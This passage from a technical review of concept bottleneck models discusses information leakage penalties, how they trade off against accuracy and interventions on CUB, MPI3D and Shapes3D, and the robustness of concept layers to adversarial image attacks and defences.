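Accuracy did not fall in proportion to the nuisance information removed. Going from the CBM to the low penalty removed 17.4 points of nuisance information and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while going from the low to the medium penalty removed only 4.0 more points and lowered accuracy by another 46.7. So most of what the low penalty removed was either redundant or useless for the task, unlike most of what the medium penalty then removed. Someone who needs accuracy might therefore accept the low setting, which removed more than half of the measured leak, but couldn't safely assume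 that another small step would reduce accuracy as little.

On CUB, the low and medium penalties left accuracy within a point of the CBM's. The gain of 0.7 points at low γ is too small to support a conclusion. The result probably differs from MPI3D because the bird labels overlap heavily. A species with a black wing often has a black tail and a black back, so several of the remaining labels can help replace a missing one. In MPI3D the properties vary independently, so an image's other labels give no information about a withheld one. Espinosa Zarlenga found a related pattern when he varied the number of training concepts on CUB. A short concept list hurt models whose training limits leakage about the target, such as independent CBMs, more than models without that limit.

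If the labels are still sufficient, the drop to 73.5% at high γ needs another explanation. When a concept is hard to see, an ordinary soft score can indicate uncertainty, and joint training can also adjust the score to help predict the species. A strong squared-error penalty limits that adjustment, so f receives the concept predictor's mistakes uncorrected. Koh and colleagues found a similar gap of about four points between joint training and training that fits the concepts alone.

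These results cannot be compared directly with the CIBM's on CUB because the two groups started from different models. The ordinary CBM of Almudévar and colleagues reached 77.6%, while the soft joint CBM of Galliamov and colleagues reached 70.8%.

The accuracy figures are also easy to confuse with those of an unrelated method that shares the abbreviation MCBM. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model with nested predictors that can work from the first 16 bird concepts or from all 112. The model doesn't use this penalty, but its standard version reaches 73.2% on CUB, almost the same as the high-γ result above.

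### Why the penalty did almost nothing on CIFAR-10

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the penalty removed almost none of the nuisance information. One possible reason follows from the squared error itself. If a concept is hard to judge from a photograph, the score that minimises the average squared error isn't +3 or −3 but a compromise. For photographs that have the label "present" 80% of the time, it is

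0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.8

For photographs that have the concept 60% of the time, the score is 0.6. The score is again a graded probability, now on a scale from −3 to 3, and it reveals how ambiguous the photograph is. Mahinpei and colleagues showed with their handwritten digits how much else such a score can reveal. Raising γ can't remove this kind of leak, because the graded score minimises the penalty when the label is uncertain. The score could be perfectly minimal only if every photograph showed clearly whether the concept was present.

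This would explain the contrast with MPI3D, where properties such as the object's colour are clear in each image. It remains a conjecture for CIFAR-10. Plotting the scores for each label would be enough to test it, since ambiguous concepts should produce scores spread between the two targets.

The penalty is computed from the recorded labels, so it offers no protection against labelling errors and may make them more harmful. Suppose a bird clearly has a red wing, the model gives that concept a score of 3, and an annotator has marked it as absent. The usual concept loss is then about 3 nats, and its gradient with respect to the score never exceeds 1 in size. The squared error is 18 nats, with a gradient of 6. At γ = 1, the penalty therefore pushes the score towards the wrong label about six times as strongly as the concept loss does. If the network can recognise the individual photograph,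 it may learn to output −3 for it.

### How 2.5% can carry the whole answer

Parisini and colleagues also used Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated images of 3D shapes. On this dataset, the MCBM with a low γ kept only 2.5% of the nuisance information and still had a task accuracy of 100%.

This could be a good result if the labelled concepts nearly determine the target and the model needs only a little more information. But the percentage may also miss much of what f uses. Six properties generate the 480,000 images in the collection, so together they have an entropy of 18.9 bits, and 2.5% of that is less than half a bit. With half a bit of information, nobody can answer a balanced yes-or-no question correctly more than about 89% of the time. If the task depends on even one such question that the labels don't answer, the scores must have held more information than the 2.5% figure suggests.

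A small average can hide a large leak in two ways. One score may hold a lot about one property while the others hold nothing, so averaging over scores or properties dilutes the leak, or many scores may each hold a little. Suppose a layer has 112 scores, and each shifts up by 0.19 if a yes-or-no nuisance is present and down by 0.19 if it is absent. A red-winged bird then gets 3.19 or 2.81 instead of 3. With noise of 1, each score on its own removes about 2.5% of the uncertainty about the nuisance. But the noise is independent across scores and mostly cancels when f adds the shifts together, so f can identify the nuisance about 98% of the time, while every concept remains perfectly readable. Shapes3D has far fewer concepts, so concentration in one score is the more likely explanation there, but a long concept list like CUB's could easily have a leak spread thinly across many scores.

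The size of the residue is therefore a poor measure of how much it influences decisions. A model that kept 6.7% on MPI3D got most answers wrong, while one that kept 2.5% on Shapes3D got none wrong. The behavioural test of Skirzyński and colleagues is more informative. Applying it here would mean replacing each score with exactly +3 or −3, according to its sign, and measuring how far accuracy drops.

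### Correcting a concept

Concept accuracy can stay high even when task accuracy collapses, because the penalty and the concept loss pull each score towards the same side. A person may therefore see a wrong answer beside a list of correct concepts, in which case there are no concept errors to correct and correcting concepts won't help.

To correct a wrong concept, a person has to replace its score, and Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary CBMs provide no sound way to choose the new one. These models learn to predict a concept from a score, but an intervention requires a score for a given concept, and many different scores correspond to "red wing". To mark a concept as present, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of its training scores, which is an extreme value rather than a typical one. If only 3% of the photographs show the concept, the 95th percentile belongs to a photograph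 without it, so the intervention would insert a score that means "absent".

An MCBM's training determines which value to use for a correction. The target distribution for "present" is centred on 3, so the person sets the score to 3. If the penalty has worked, f was trained on scores around 3 for nearly every photograph with that label, so the corrected value is similar to those in its training data.

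How well this works depends on γ. In the earlier compromise at γ = 0.5, species A has a score of 3.9 and species B has 2.1. Setting a score of 2.1 to 3 doesn't change the concept, but it erases part of the evidence for species B. With a high γ, the score is already close to 3, so confirming a correct concept changes almost nothing. However, f then lacks the extra evidence even before the intervention. An intervention curve may rise steeply just because it starts from a lower accuracy, so the curves need to be compared at the same number of corrected concepts as well as by their slope.

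Espinosa Zarlenga names Almudévar and colleagues among those who want to remove leakage, but he argues that a model can keep some leakage and still respond well to interventions, provided that its training also minimises the task loss with all concepts set to their correct values. He also disputes that removing leakage makes the reasoning fully visible, because even a model without leakage can't fully explain its prediction in terms of an incomplete concept list. The MPI3D results fit his second point, since the high-γ model relies only on the listed concepts and they don't suffice for the task. But the results also show why a user would want to know about leakage, because the ordinary CBM gave no sign that its 99.9% accuracy depended on properties missing from its concept list.

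### Choosing γ without labels for the nuisances

Almudévar and colleagues could measure nuisance information because they had labels for properties that they hid from the model. Someone building a real system would normally add such labels to the concept set, leaving none to test with. The researchers therefore looked for measures that need only the concept labels and could replace the nuisance measure when choosing γ. They considered three, the Oracle Impurity Score and the two below, and checked how well each one's ranking of models agreed with the ranking by nuisance information.

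- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of numbers by asking whether they place the same examples close together. Scores that hold only the labels should group the photographs just as the labels do.
- Disentanglement is high when each score helps to predict only one concept.

A stand-in can be useful without measuring leakage in bits, as long as it ranks models correctly. But each of these can miss a leak completely. In the four-species example, the soft scores of 0.91, 0.83, 0.17 and 0.09 identify the species exactly. Yet their linear CKA with the labels 1, 1, 0 and 0 is 0.99 out of 1, because the differences between species with the same label are small compared with the gap between red and not red. Disentanglement and the Oracle Impurity Score both test only whether a concept's score contains information about other labelled concepts, so they miss leaked information about anything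 unlabelled.

They work best as a first filter, when the leaks are large and the withheld properties resemble the labelled ones. Agreement on datasets such as MPI3D can't show that they would rank models correctly when the important nuisance factor is unlabelled.

### Penalising only what helps with the target

The MCBM penalty treats all surplus information alike. A score that reveals the camera height incurs the same penalty as one that reveals the species to the same degree. Moreau and colleagues use a narrower penalty in their f-CBM, a concept model for news articles with images. For each concept, the training loss includes

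[(I(ĉ_j;y) − I(c_j;y)) / H(y)]²

This penalty is the CTL score from Parisini and colleagues, squared instead of cut off at zero. It rises when a concept score holds more information about the target than the true concept label does. It also rises when the concept score holds less, so losing useful concept information is penalised too.

The f-CBM and MCBM penalties fail in different ways. If a "red wing" score encodes the camera height, and the height has nothing to do with the species, the f-CBM penalty is zero but the MCBM penalty isn't. This matters for robustness because an attacker may be able to move the score through a detail that is useless on ordinary photographs. The f-CBM penalty also inherits a weakness of CTL, which is that a loss of concept information can cancel a leak about the target. The squared error would increase with both changes, since each moves the score away from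 its target value.

Moreau and colleagues penalise only the leakage about the target because they found that it goes together with leakage between concepts in their jointly trained models. They also found less of it in concepts that the model detected well than in those it detected badly. They replace the linear f with a layer that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class, so that f can use the concepts more flexibly and depends less on information beyond the concept labels. With both changes, they report that leakage falls drastically while accuracy matches that of models without a concept layer.

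However, their starting point was unusually favourable. On a collection of news articles, the concept model already reached 98.1% accuracy without the leakage penalty, against 98.5% for a network with no concept layer. A language model had proposed the concepts specifically to tell the news categories apart, so they probably covered most of the information the task needed. The MPI3D test withheld part of that information, and accuracy could not be preserved in the same way.

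## Must accuracy fall when the extra information is removed?

Accuracy has to fall if a model relied on the extra information and the concept labels can't replace it. But a penalty can raise accuracy by making it harder for the model to memorise its training photographs. The CIBM and MCBM results look contradictory partly because the balance of these two effects differs between them.

### The limit set by the labels

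Suppose a penalty works perfectly, so that ĉ depends on x only through the labels c. For someone who already knows c, the concept layer then adds nothing about the target, so I(y;ĉ|c) = 0. Knowing ĉ and c together is at least as good as knowing ĉ alone, which gives

I(y;ĉ) ≤ I(y;ĉ,c) = I(y;c) + I(y;ĉ|c) = I(y;c)

The photograph itself usually holds more. If the labels reveal nothing about the target that the photograph doesn't, then

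I(x;y) = I(y;c) + I(x;y|c)

A strict concept layer therefore loses at least I(x;y|c) bits of information about the target. This quantity is zero when the concept set is complete. A better network or training method can't recover the loss, because the limit depends only on the data and the labels.

In the earlier example of four equally common species, suppose the only label is "red wing", which separates A and B from C and D. The photograph contains 2 bits of information about the species and the label contains 1, so the label lacks 1 bit. A predictor that receives only the label is right 50% of the time, because two species remain possible. Leaking the missing bit brings accuracy back to 100%. Smaller leaks also raise accuracy, and the first fraction of a bit raises it most.

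| Leaked information about the species | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.1 bits | 68% |
| 0.5 bits | 89% |
| 0.9 bits | 99% |
| 1 bit | 100% |

If a penalty removes a leak gradually, most of the loss in accuracy will therefore come at the end. This may partly explain why the MCBM's accuracy on MPI3D fell so much when the penalty rose from low to medium, although that step removed less information than the one before. It also means that training strongly favours retaining even a leak that is too small for most measures to detect.

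The MPI3D experiment shows this limit. Almudévar and colleagues had models predict an object's shape but supplied concept labels only for its colour, its size, the camera height and the background colour. The high-γ MCBM reached 24.9% accuracy. An autoregressive CBM and a stochastic CBM, which model how concepts depend on one another and pass only rounded concept values to f, both reached 24.2%. On Shapes3D, these two reached 29.7% and the high-γ MCBM 30.1%. On each dataset, the methods were within a percentage point of each other despite restricting information in different ways, as expected if the labels set the limit.

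The researchers deliberately made this concept list incomplete, and nobody would choose it for a real system. The 75-point loss therefore illustrates the limit but isn't an estimate of how much strictness normally lowers accuracy.

### Why one penalty seemed to help and the other to hurt

Galliamov and colleagues report that the CIBM improved accuracy on CUB, but the high-γ MCBM was less accurate than the ordinary CBM on all five datasets that Almudévar and colleagues tested. The table compares the soft joint CIBM, trained with IB_B, with the high-γ MCBM.

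| | CIBM on CUB | MCBM on CUB | MCBM on MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts supplied | all 112 | 12 of 27 groups | 4 properties |
| Network without concepts | 91.9% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary CBM | 70.8% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| CBM with the penalty | 72.7% | 73.5% | 24.9% |

The concept sets differ in completeness. Galliamov and colleagues used all 112 bird concepts with majority-voted labels, which give each species its own profile. I(x;y|c) is therefore zero and the maximum accuracy is 100%, so even a penalty that removed all the extra information wouldn't have to reduce accuracy. Real models stay far below 100% because they predict some concepts incorrectly. At 95.6% concept accuracy, a typical photograph has about five wrong values out of 112.

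Almudévar and colleagues kept only 12 randomly selected groups of bird attributes, but these seem to be enough to identify most species. The autoregressive and stochastic models, with rounded values, still reached 75.5% and 73.5% accuracy. On AwA2, with 20 of 85 attributes, the stochastic model reached 91.8%, slightly above the ordinary CBM's 91.1%. A short list of concepts can be nearly complete if the concepts overlap, so the number of missing concepts is not a reliable measure of how much information is missing.

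The penalties also differ in what they discourage. At β = 0.5, the CIBM objective still gives a net reward for every leaked bit about the target, so it wouldn't push a model down to the ceiling even with an incomplete concept set. Galliamov and colleagues removed half of the bird concepts but reported only leakage scores for those models. Class accuracy in the same runs would have shown whether the CIBM gains persist when concepts are missing.

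The two baseline networks without concepts also differ by 14.5 points on CUB, so differences in training and architecture affect accuracy there several times more than either penalty does. The CIBM's "gain" and the MCBM's "loss" leave the two models' accuracies within a point of each other.

### Better learning from few photographs

A model's accuracy can fall short of its ceiling because the model has learned poorly from limited data. Galliamov and colleagues had only about 24 training photographs per species, which are easy to memorise. Compression or noise makes memorisation harder, so test accuracy can rise even though the layer holds less information.

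Training their ordinary CBM ten times longer raised species accuracy by almost nine points, while concept accuracy rose only from 95.6% to 95.7%. The concept list didn't change, so an incomplete list can't explain the lower species accuracy after shorter training.

Results from their sequential models support the same conclusion, as the two CIBM losses raised accuracy from 64.0% to 67.3% and 66.4%. These models aren't trained jointly, so the gain can't come from suppressing a leak that joint training creates. Better generalisation is a more likely cause.

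Gains of this kind should shrink as the training set grows, because a model with enough examples learns by itself which details are accidental. But more data doesn't raise the ceiling on accuracy, because even with a million photographs of the four species, the label "red wing" would still leave two candidates.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

Because of this ceiling, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that researchers should often encourage leakage. He considers incomplete concept sets normal because labels are expensive and it is hard to predict which concepts a future task will need. For example, a list without "scales" can make reptiles hard to identify. Language models can propose concepts, but models built on these lists still perform worse than ordinary networks, which implies that the lists omit some information in the input. Specialised fields may also need concepts that general-purpose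 models haven't learned or that are hard to put into words.

If the concept set is incomplete, a pure representation of the labels can't hold the missing I(x;y|c) bits, so an accurate model has to get them from somewhere else. Espinosa Zarlenga adds, citing user studies, that people dislike giving up accuracy even for a more interpretable model. The need for another source of information follows from the mathematics, but this last point is a judgement about what users want, and a hospital that has to justify each decision may weigh the trade-off differently.

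He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation ĉ_i into a part c̄_i that an intervention overwrites and a residual r_i that it leaves alone, and let r stand for all the residuals together. The conditions are

- sufficiency: I(y;r|c) ≈ I(x;y|c), so the residuals supply everything about the target that the labels lack;
- localisation: I(y;c̄_i|r_i,ĉ_₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y;c_i|c_₋ᵢ), so the overwritten part contributes what its label would contribute. The subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

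In the four-species example, let c̄ be a clean zero or one for "red wing", and let r be beak length, which separates A from B and C from D. Both conditions hold, because c̄ supplies one bit of the species label and r supplies the other. If r instead identifies the species by itself, it is still sufficient, but c̄ adds nothing to it, so localisation fails. The predictor could then work without using c̄, in which case correcting the wing value would change nothing. The leaking soft score from earlier is also a problem, because an intervention replaces the whole number and leaves no residual.

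### Training for benign leakage

The slides for his conference presentation, *Position* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), state the proposed loss compactly:

L_total = L_CBM + λ_int L_int

L_CBM is the model's usual loss. L_int is the task loss after every concept has been set to its true value, and λ_int is its weight. L_int thus measures how well f can name the species from correct concepts plus whatever the residuals hold. Computing it takes one extra pass through f, which added about 10% to the training time for a concept embedding model.

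A short proof connects L_int to sufficiency. After the interventions, f receives c and r. The lowest cross-entropy that any predictor can reach is

H(y|c,r) = H(y|c) − I(y;r|c)

The data fix H(y|c), so minimising the loss over the encoder maximises I(y;r|c), which can't exceed I(x;y|c). The proof assumes that f is flexible enough to reach the minimum and that interventions separate the layer cleanly into c and r.

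But the loss doesn't guarantee localisation. In the example, L_int falls to zero whether the residual encodes the beak or the species. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that optimising localisation directly is probably intractable, so he relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions first. He argues that because f already receives the correct concepts during training, the simplest solution is to use them directly and take only the remaining information from the residuals.

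In one experiment that supports this, an ordinary network was trained with L_int but no concept loss, and 22 of its internal values were overwritten with true concept labels during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and its own values at those positions predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. This is well above chance but far below the roughly 94% achieved by models that learn directly from concept labels.

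### What the leaky models achieved

For the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of CUB's 28 concept groups, which left 22 concepts. He compared an independent CBM, which served as the model with minimal leakage, with a hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unlabelled values to the concept layer. With λ_int = 5, the hybrid identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. Their concept AUCs were almost equal, at 93.7% for the hybrid and 93.9% for the independent model. After several concepts were corrected, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 corrected.

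Interventions that corrected the hybrid's concepts raised its accuracy only when L_int was used. On the complete set of 112 concepts, leaky models responded to corrections even without L_int, though some did so only weakly. So leakage harms interventions most when the concept list is short, which is also when a model's accuracy depends most on the leaked information.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared which inputs f weighs most heavily for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five largest weights matched the independent model's top five. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He concludes that the well-trained hybrid uses the concepts much as a non-leaky model does.

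I find this comparison less convincing than the intervention results. Five large weights on concepts can have less effect than 500 smaller weights on unlabelled values. If each smaller weight were a tenth of the size and they all acted in the same direction, their combined effect would be ten times larger. The accuracy gap suggests that the unlabelled values do affect the hybrid's predictions a lot, since the hybrid was right and the independent model wrong on at least a quarter of the test photographs.

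The method is also limited in ordinary CBMs. On AwA2 with only 9 of 85 concepts, L_int raised the initial accuracy of joint models with soft scores above that of independent models. But their accuracy fell as someone corrected their concepts, because each correction erased the extra information in that score. A model can keep leaked information and still allow corrections only if that information is stored in a different part of the layer from the scores being corrected.

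### The case for strict removal

Almudévar and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable, even informative, because it shows that the model was using something other than its concepts. They argue that a user who changes ĉ_j in a leaky model may also change an unlabelled property, so the user can't attribute the new prediction to the concept. Parisini and colleagues make the same point with their cancer-treatment example and add that a clinician can't supervise a recommendation that depends on hidden information.

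The intervention experiments by Almudévar and colleagues partly support this position. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary CBMs. MCBMs improved more reliably, and their gains were larger with a high γ once many concepts were corrected. But the lowest errors came from low and medium γ, especially while some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where every model held little nuisance information, the methods performed almost identically. The results therefore favour reducing leakage, but they don't show that removing the last small amount helps a user.

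If a residual channel keeps its information when a user corrects the concepts, much of the objection about interventions no longer applies. In the cancer example, a separate channel could carry the hint about metastases, and correcting the tumour grade would leave it intact. The objection about explanations remains, because the clinician still can't see the hint.

A strict model's listed concepts fully explain why it answered "A", because the answer depends only on them. They don't explain why the bird belongs to species A, because they aren't enough to determine the species. Espinosa Zarlenga's reply, that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set, doesn't separate these two kinds of explanation. Someone who wants the right answer will prefer the leaky model, but an auditor who needs to know what the answer depended on has reason to prefer the strict one.

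He doesn't try to refute the safety objection. He accepts that leakage can help a model exploit spurious correlations, and that shifts in the data can make leaky models respond badly to corrections, but he treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

This is a large omission for robustness, because sufficiency requires the residuals to hold everything that predicts the target beyond the labels. Suppose that in an incomplete version of the bird task, every species appears in front of its own type of background, as in the test by Koh and colleagues. The background then supplies all the missing information. A residual that records it satisfies the sufficiency condition, but the model fails when the backgrounds change. "Benign" here means compatible with accuracy and interventions on data like the training data, but not necessarily safe.

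### Removed, or only moved?

Several designs are meant to keep both accuracy and meaningful concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) introduced an early one, which combines hard concepts with changes to the concept set and the concept predictor. The design can also add a side channel of extra, unlabelled concepts to make up for missing ones. The paper reports accuracy competitive with leaky models and much better responses to interventions. Galliamov and colleagues, however, say the side channel makes a model less able to benefit from corrections.

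Rounding keeps the extra detail out of the decision but doesn't remove it from the network. In the MPI3D experiment, the autoregressive model's scores held 28.2% of the nuisance information before rounding, almost the same as an ordinary CBM's 28.1%, but the autoregressive model's predictor never received it. Adding a latent concept lets some of this information reach the predictor. If the latent concepts are also zeros and ones, m of them can carry at most m bits. In the four-species example, one such concept would restore 100% accuracy, but it would also restore the exploitable detail in an unnamed value.

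The hybrid CBM moves the detail in the same way but without the cap, since its 500 values are continuous. On SUN, a scene dataset with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the residual values at random during training to reduce memorisation of individual images. Almudévar and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, suggest nearly the same architecture as future work, with an extra variable for unlabelled information that helps with the task, while the named scores stay strict.

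Moving the detail has practical value even though it removes nothing. A developer who knows where the unlabelled information sits can switch that channel off and measure how many answers change. Unlike L_int, a penalty on I(x;r) could also distinguish between the two residuals in the example. The residual that records the beak would incur a penalty of β and the one that encodes the species 2β, so training would favour the first, which is also the localised one. But the penalty would be the same for a fragile bit and a robust bit, so it wouldn't favour a beak over a background that predicts the species equally well.

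Of these options, only adding labelled concepts raises the maximum accuracy a strict model can reach. With a second label for "long beak", the two labels determine all four species, so a strict model can reach 100%. An attacker can still try to change the beak score, but a change that makes f predict the wrong species also appears in the concept readout, where a person can notice and correct it.

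Longer concept lists also cause problems. Some of SUN's attributes, such as "moist", are ambiguous, which encourages graded scores. With a list as complete as CUB's, a network can predict "red wing" by recognising the species from its habitat, and even the strict MCBM penalty does not prevent this.

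## How do concept layers hold up under deliberate attack?

An ordinary classifier gives an attacker one thing to change, its answer. A concept bottleneck model gives an attacker two, because people also read its concepts and act on them. An attack can therefore have any of these aims:

- A wrong answer with unchanged concepts. The predicted species changes while the readout still lists a red wing, as in the four-species example.
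- Wrong concepts with an unchanged answer. A knee x-ray keeps its arthritis grade, but the readout now lists a bone spur that isn't there, and a doctor may treat it.
- Wrong concepts and a wrong answer. The false concepts support the false answer, so the mistake looks well explained.

Removing leakage can stop an attacker from changing the predicted species without changing a visible concept. If f receives only rounded concept values, two images with the same readout always get the same answer. But rounding doesn't make the concepts themselves any harder to change.

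### Wrong concepts behind a right answer

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks that change a model's predicted concepts without changing its answer. The attacker can change every pixel by a small, fixed amount. The attacks were tested on 500 random images from each of three datasets: CUB, knee x-rays, and handwritten digits with 12 concepts. Images that the model already misclassified were skipped.

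The table shows how often an attack erased a concept that the model had detected. On the x-rays, where concepts are graded, it shows how often the attack changed a concept's value by more than 2.

| Training | Digits | CUB | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with the defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with the defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

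Hybrid training fits only the concept predictor for the first half of the epochs and then the whole model at a lower learning rate. A conventional attack on the answer erased at most 4% of the concepts in the joint models, so resistance to such an attack would be weak evidence that the concepts are safe.

Attacks can also add concepts. In the joint bird model, 92% of the original concepts remained, and false ones appeared equal to 33% of the original number. The false concepts are harder to notice because most of the readout is still correct.

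Soft scores help explain why the answer can stay the same when an attack removes a concept from the readout. A concept disappears from the readout when its score drops below 0.5, but a linear f has no such threshold. Moving a score from 0.55 to 0.45 therefore removes the concept from the readout but changes the weighted sum by only a tenth of that concept's weight.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint models are more vulnerable because joint training can tie the concept scores to the answer through chance correlations. This would fit the leakage results. But when they tried to disturb all the x-ray concepts at once, the average change was smaller in the joint model (0.57) than in the sequential one (1.06).

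The defence is a form of adversarial training. Each training step slightly changes the images to make the concept predictions worse, and trains the model on both the original and changed images. The loss gains a third term, α L_c(g(x̃), c), where x̃ is the changed image. On CUB, this roughly halved the joint model's erasure rate, from 66% to 32%. The defence didn't help equally against every attack. The defended hybrid model predicted more false bird concepts under attack than the defended joint model, 23% compared with 13%.

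The researchers ran the same attacks on defended and undefended models. This is a reasonable test of adversarial training, which adds no component that an adaptive attack would need to get around, though it would be a weak test of most other defences. Larger pixel changes still raised the attacks' success rates, so the defence makes concept attacks harder within a limited range but doesn't prevent them.

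### Are ordinary networks easier to fool?

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether it is harder to force a wrong answer from a CBM than from an ordinary image network. They used three standard attacks, with an attacker who knows the model's architecture and all its weights, on data that included CUB and handwritten digits. They report that CBMs kept higher accuracy than the ordinary networks, especially after sequential training.

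This conflicts with the idea that a concept layer merely adds another weak point. It is compatible with the findings of Sinha and colleagues, since a model's answer can stay the same while its concepts change. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage as holding under weak to moderate attacks, so it may not extend to stronger ones.

Rasheed and colleagues offer two explanations, but neither establishes the advantage. One concerns the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how strongly a tiny change in x affects the answer. In a CBM, this gradient is the product of the gradients of f and g. They argue that it must be smaller than in an ordinary network because g passes on only relevant concepts. But they also point out that an ordinary network is a chain of two functions too. The concept labels specify which scores g should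 give the training photographs, but they don't limit how steeply those scores may change between a photograph and a slightly altered copy.

The other explanation is that the concept layer filters out irrelevant information. In this report's notation, they measure the amount removed as

ΔI = H(y|x,ĉ) − H(y|x)

The network computes the concept scores ĉ from the photograph x, so they add no information beyond what x contains. The two terms are therefore equal, and ΔI is zero for every CBM, however much its concept layer filters. The measured advantage could still be real, but this calculation is no evidence that compression causes it.

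### Letting the other concepts outvote a wrong one

Instead of protecting each concept, a model can try to reach the right answer despite a wrong one. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, built such a model. A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) first estimates attributes such as colour and shape, each with several possible values. The circuit is a network of sums and products that has learned how often each class occurs with each combination of attributes. For a combination a = (a₁, …, a_K), the model computes

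P(y|x) = Σ_a P(a₁|x) × … × P(a_K|x) × P(y|a)

This final step can't amplify an attack. If an attacker shifts 10% of the probability from one combination to others, at most 10% of the class probability can move. The linear f of a standard CBM has no such limit, because a large weight turns a small change in a score into a large change in the sum.

The robust version, RNPC, works like an error-correcting code. In one of its test datasets, each image shows five handwritten digits side by side, and the task is to find their sum. Only ten sequences of digits occur, and any two of them differ in all five places. If an attack makes the model read 63746 as 63146, the correct sequence can still be identified, because 63746 differs from that reading in one place and every other permitted sequence differs from it in at least four. For each class, RNPC adds up the probabilities of all combinations that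 differ from one of the class's usual combinations in at most a fixed number of places, called the radius, which is 2 for these digits.

Chen and Zhao's attacker knows the model and changes the pixels to make the attribute predictions wrong, usually one attribute at a time. On unaltered five-digit images, a standard CBM and the NPC both reached 99.4% accuracy, and the RNPC reached 99.5%. At the largest pixel change, 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, the CBM and the NPC fell below 40%, while the RNPC stayed above 80%. Accuracy on the attacked digit was close to zero, so the improvement came entirely from how the RNPC combined the digits.

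However, the attack targeted the attribute predictions, while the defence is in the step that follows them. Random misreadings will usually produce a sequence that doesn't match any class, which RNPC handles best. An adaptive attack would take that step into account and could target the final answer, so 80% is probably too optimistic for that case.

The evidence that RNPC is more robust than NPC has to come from the experiments, because Chen and Zhao's theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem assumes that no permitted change to the image alters the probability of any attribute value by more than a factor of e^ε. With K attributes and α = e^(Kε) − 1, it bounds the damage to RNPC by α and the damage to NPC by αN/2, where N is the number of possible combinations of attribute values, or 100,000 for five digits. But the same assumption implies a much tighter bound for NPC. Each combination's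 probability changes by at most a fraction α of itself, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the damage, defined as half the total change, is at most α/2. This is half the theorem's bound for RNPC.

Those experiments used classes chosen to be far apart. In the full collection of German traffic signs, some signs differ in only one attribute, so the radius is zero, which leaves no room to correct an error. Chen and Zhao therefore grouped selected signs into four broad classes, which gave a radius of 1. Even then, an attack on one attribute often changed others. They suspect that the network had learned to infer "white" from a diamond shape because the two always occurred together. RNPC's advantage over the standard CBM shrank as the pixel changes grew. Adversarial training reduced the spread between attributes and made both NPC and RNPC more robust.

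One side experiment shows why stability alone is a poor goal. When the radius was raised to 5 on the five-digit task, every class accepted every sequence, so the model's answer no longer depended on the image. This made the model perfectly stable, but its accuracy was only 29.9%, both on clean images and under attack.

### A stability penalty on the second half of the model

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calls the concept layer a previously unexplored target, although Sinha and colleagues had attacked concept predictions four years earlier. What is new is the defence, SPECTRA, which tries to increase the change in the concept scores needed to alter the species. With a linear f, the distance from the true labels c to the boundary between species y and species t is

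D = (score of y − score of t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖

where w_y and w_t are the weights that f gives the concepts for each species. Training adds the penalty −log(1 + D²), which falls as D grows. Sridhar tested it on 15 bird species with 312 concepts.

| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy on clean images | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | about 4,250 |
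| 0.3 | 54.9% | about 49 million |

The distance of over 4,200 and the accuracy loss of only 2.2 points that the abstract reports together come from different models. The model with the large distance lost more than ten points of accuracy, and the model that lost 2.2 points had a distance of 14.3.

The largest values also can't be distances within the concept layer. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. The model's 61.6% accuracy on 15 species means that f must predict more than one species, so some set of scores within 17.7 of any starting point changes its answer. The discrepancy likely comes from the algorithm, which by default looks for a change that puts the target species ahead of all the others by exactly the same small amount. The target species only needs to rank first, so the result can greatly overstate the smallest harmful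 change.

SPECTRA also leaves the image network largely unchanged. The penalty depends on the true labels and the weights of f, so it doesn't directly train g to produce steadier scores. Sridhar argues that the protection carries over to pixels. If a change in x can move ĉ by at most L times its own size, moving ĉ by D requires a pixel change of at least D/L. This is correct, but the paper gives no value for L, which can be very large in a deep network. If D and L both grow tenfold, the guaranteed minimum pixel change stays the same.

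The paper reports no accuracy under attack and includes no adaptive attack. It shows two altered photographs that change the ordinary model's answer but not SPECTRA's. These illustrate how the defence is meant to work, but two examples are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

### Changing the bird instead of the pixels

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 image network with a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network. Both models used the same underlying network, so any differences should come mainly from the concept layer.

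The attacks act on an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture of a bird. While doing so, it represents 15 concepts that the researchers can change. A latent-space attack alters the code slightly. A concept-space attack alters the generator's concepts, such as the colour of the wing. In both cases the classifiers receive only the finished picture, so the researchers can also run a concept-space attack on a network without a concept layer.

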